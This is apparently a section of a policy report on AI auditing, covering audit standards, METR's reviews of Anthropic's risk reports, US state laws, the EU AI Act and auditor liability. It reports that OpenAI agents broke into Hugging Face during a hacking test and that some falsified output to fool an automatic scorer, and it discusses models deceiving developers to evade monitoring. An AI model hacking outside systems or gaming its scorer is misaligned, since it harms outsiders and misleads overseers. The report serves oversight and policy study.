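Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks. Without a common rule for reporting test conditions such as time limits, a buyer cannot tell whether a better score reflects a better model. GPT-5.5, for example, has two very different scores on ExploitGym. Developers can also keep choosing whichever test makes them look best.

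The two sides are partly talking about different standards. The evidence against early standards concerns particular tests, whereas comparing audits mostly requires common definitions, full disclosure of settings and rules on conflicts of interest. These go out of date slowly and cost a university group little. NIST similarly standardises concepts and leaves the choice of methods open.

Under this compromise, a lazy auditor can disclose everything correctly and still miss obvious flaws if the standard sets no minimum for the attacks themselves. Standards bodies could list the best published attacks, require auditors to use attacks at least as strong, and review the list every few months. University groups, which publish many of those attacks, could keep the list current if somebody paid them to.

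## What happens after an audit result

An audit can follow every standard, find a serious flaw and still change nothing, because most auditors cannot make the developer act. The developer decides whether to fix the flaw and often influences who may read about it. Other people can put pressure on the developer only if the auditor publishes the finding or a law gives a regulator a role.

### When publication was enough

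The best evidence that publication alone can get companies to act comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test photographs showed members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products did worst on women with darker skin. The researchers told the companies about the results and then named the companies publicly.

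*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product was wrong.

| Company | All faces, first audit | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
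| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, although IBM's product still misclassified about one in six of them. In August 2018, the two unnamed companies had error rates for this group roughly as high as the named companies' original rates.

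This suggests, but does not prove, that naming companies leads them to improve their products. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, and IBM or Microsoft may already have been preparing a better version. The named companies also knew which test they had done badly on and could have tuned their products to similar photographs, in which case the improvement for other faces would be smaller.

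Publishing security flaws is riskier and less reliable than publishing these errors. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it to attack a system, which isn't possible with a published error rate. For this reason, the CERT Coordination Center gives developers time to make repairs before it publishes a vulnerability note. Attackers also adapt, unlike photographs, so a developer who blocks the exact wording in an audit report may remain open to a slightly different one. A retest with the old attack would then exaggerate the improvement.

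Raji and Buolamwini could check the companies' progress by sending the same pictures to the new products. An outsider has no such way to check whether a company has fixed security flaws in the servers that hold its model weights. Publicly naming companies is therefore most promising for flaws that outsiders can retest, such as jailbreaks of products on sale. A university group could measure the effect of naming by testing many models, naming only some of the developers, and then attacking the successors of all the tested models with newly worded prompts.

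### How METR contradicted Anthropic

Anyone with a set of photographs could see face-analysis errors, but outsiders could not have checked the claim that METR disputed in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's August risk report partly covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, for which its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a significant speed-up in the public version, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read, and gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2.

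METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". For example, if an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, and errors in both directions were equally likely, the chance that the true figure was 2 or higher would be about 46%. Anthropic believed that its estimate was on the high side, which would make this chance lower, but a reader of the public version would not have known that the question was close.

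METR's disagreement with Anthropic was narrow. It agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so a company that waits until it is sure its models have crossed the threshold loses much of the benefit.

News coverage was less precise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's companion assessment concerned progress on well-specified tasks, and the estimate was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on it.

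Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply. On November 10, five days after METR's review, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy accepts either basis. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met without conceding that it had been wrong about the July models. METR's review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may already have been preparing it.

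An earlier exchange had a clearer effect. METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and found its argument inadequately supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned to revise the report. The August dispute was about the size of the research speedup.

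### Who may see the evidence

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites industry groups which warned that companies would assess their own risks less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. An employee who expects journalists to read a memo may leave out the most worrying possibility.

Anthropic's two versions offer a way around this problem. Staff can write candidly in the private version, and an outside auditor can tell the public whether the published version summarises it fairly. This works only if the auditor can publish an unfavourable answer.

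METR did not always have that freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto still weakens the evidence, because readers cannot know how many other reviews a company blocked. The November review came under the newer terms, which gave Anthropic no veto.

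### What American states require

METR could not have forced Anthropic to commission a review or respond to it. Three American states passed measures on outside audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, summarises all three in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

| Measure | What it does |
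|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access, the keeping of records and publication |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency bring together working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit |
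| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission recommend how to license such organisations, so that lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027 |

Only the Illinois measure requires developers to have an audit. They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a report before releasing a new or modified model. A yearly audit may be too infrequent by itself. OpenAI's strongest model for hacking changed several times in 2026, so an audit from January could have described a system that few customers still used by December.

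California's register could affect universities directly, because many researchers call any test of a commercial model an audit. If the law used the word that loosely, a group at Berkeley or Stanford that ran such tests would have to register. Under the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, most academic tests are evaluations and would not need registration. METR's refusal to call its early tests audits would then also have had a legal advantage.

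A duty to have an audit is also different from a duty to fix what the auditor finds. California's earlier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), comes closer to requiring fixes because it makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so an auditor who finds that a company has ignored its framework could supply evidence for a case.

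Outsiders can sometimes make such an accusation from public documents alone. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce the law's penalties.

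### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". The law as passed covers four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
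- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and no estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. That rules out the first three kinds. The fourth is closer because some agents falsified their output, but they did so during a test and mostly to fool an automatic scorer. Goyal and colleagues likewise attribute the lack of a reporting duty to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation.

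A lawyer could dispute the last point, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. State officials nevertheless thought the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Some exemption for tests is sensible, because without one a red team would create a reportable incident every time it provoked a model into deceiving its developer. But developers do much of their most dangerous work with unreleased models in test environments, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that such a test can harm an outsider.

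Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have stuck with his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that, after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

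Newsom responded with an executive order on September 18, 2026. Campus Technology's *California Governor Proposes Independent Watchdogs Within AI Safety System* (2026) describes three ideas that the order told officials to study:

- Large developers might have to let independent verification organisations work inside their laboratories. These auditors would judge whether a company's safety framework and risk assessments were adequate.
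- The auditors could test an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch".
- The duty to report could extend to cases in which an AI system appears to evade its controls or go beyond its intended boundaries.

Officials had until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. The order itself places no duty on any AI company. If lawmakers adopted the third idea, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be reportable even if it injured no one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

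### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay.

The EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the office can demand access, including to source code. This avoids a weakness of most American arrangements, in which the company chooses its auditor. But because the act does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator, it produces an outside audit only when the office decides to carry one out.

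The EU's Code of Practice goes further by committing companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models, in addition to their own staff. The two main exceptions are for a model that is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and for a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole where evaluators are scarce. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it obeys the act.

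Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, writes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under EU law and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Herbosch worries that the act may not cover future incidents, because it defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escaped from a test but was stopped by luck before doing damage might fall outside this definition, although an auditor would learn almost as much from that escape as from one that caused harm.

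### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with a task force that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

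| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check compliance |

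Under the accord, as Desai describes it, a company's internal teams must address the risks, and an independent committee of its board must oversee both the findings and the response. The accord does not provide for an outsider to settle the matter if the company disputes a finding.

Desai's complaint about auditors' qualifications and independence extends to conflicts of interest, for which the accord has no rules. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and keep its promise without receiving a report for years.

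Another problem is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own standards could give a good report to a company with very weak ones. Standards that applied to all six companies would make their audits comparable.

Even the accord's word "hire" is open to interpretation. Anthropic's commercial arrangement with Accenture fits the word better than its arrangement with METR, which takes no payment but has closer access. A company could satisfy the accord with the less thorough of two such arrangements.

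### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make two kinds of mistakes. In a false alarm, the auditor reports a flaw that isn't there, which harms the developer. In a false pass, the auditor misses a real flaw, which harms the people who rely on the system.

Auditors are more likely to learn of false alarms than false passes, because developers have a strong reason to complain about false alarms. When outsiders disputed a flaw that the fuzzer GRIEF had found in vLLM, a public database marked the entry as disputed, so later readers could see both sides. A developer that receives a false pass has little reason to report it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone attacks the system. If auditors correct only the results that developers complain about, their published results will come to favour developers.

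Letting a company check a draft is a good way to catch factual errors, provided that readers can see what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made minor wording changes and clarifications after Anthropic's feedback. For the February report, METR went further and published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the revisions it expected from Anthropic, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore tell whether a difference between the reviews comes from METR changing its mind or from Anthropic revising its report. METR also promised another update if the final revisions materially affected its opinion.

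False passes need a different remedy, since nobody involved has much reason to look for them. A second team could repeat a random sample of audits, as the researchers did with pollution measurements in Gujarat. Regular retests would also help. According to Desai, the joint certification from the accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company includes new tests of AI agents every quarter. Accreditation bodies could then withdraw approval from auditors whose passes often proved wrong.

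### Whether auditors should pay for false assurance

An auditor gives false assurance by vouching for a system that does not deserve it. In financial auditing, American law lets investors sue an accountant who certified false accounts for a public offering of shares, unless the accountant had investigated with reasonable care.

Courts have been more cautious about holding auditors liable to other people who might read an audit. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, a lender had relied on a balance sheet that an accounting firm had carelessly approved. The court refused to hold the firm liable to the lender for negligence, because a single mistake could then expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. It left open a claim of fraud. The same concern applies to AI, because millions of people might use an assistant that an auditor had approved, and most would have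 no contract with the auditor.

An invented example shows how quickly liability could outgrow the fee. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of assurance. There is a 2% chance that the auditor misses a flaw which later causes $100 million of damage, and a court would blame the auditor in one of four such cases. The expected cost is

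0.02 × 0.25 × $100 million = $500,000

so the risk consumes the whole fee. A large firm can spread it over hundreds of audits and buy insurance. A university group that does one audit a year cannot spread it, and if it works for free, it has no fee to set against the risk.

A commenter told NTIA that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, an AI audit should stay as close as possible to a series of yes-or-no questions. A court can check the answer to "Did the assistant send a file outside the company in any of these 500 tests?" but not the answer to "Is the assistant secure?" Customers want the second question answered, but auditors who fear lawsuits may refuse to address it. NTIA concluded that auditors should disclose their scope and methods whichever approach they take, and that disclosure matters most when an audit weighs many factors without an agreed standard.

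Nobody appears to have studied whether liability would drive university groups away from AI audits, but it would probably deter them from signing opinions on a product's security much more than from publishing benchmark scores. CyberGym reports how many tasks a model solved and doesn't promise that any product is safe, so a company that relied on the score and was then attacked would have trouble showing that the researchers had promised it anything. Open-source licences also usually disclaim any warranty for the software. A university that signed an opinion on a product's security would lose most of this protection, and its lawyers might well tell it not to sign.

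Complete immunity would keep universities in the market, but it would also remove a reason to be careful, and commercial firms would ask for the same treatment. Lawmakers could instead hold auditors liable only if they were negligent or did not follow their stated method, and limit the damages for honest mistakes. German law already caps the liability of company auditors for ordinary negligence. A cap tied to the fee would suit paid auditors, but academics who charge nothing would need a separate rule, because their cap would be zero.
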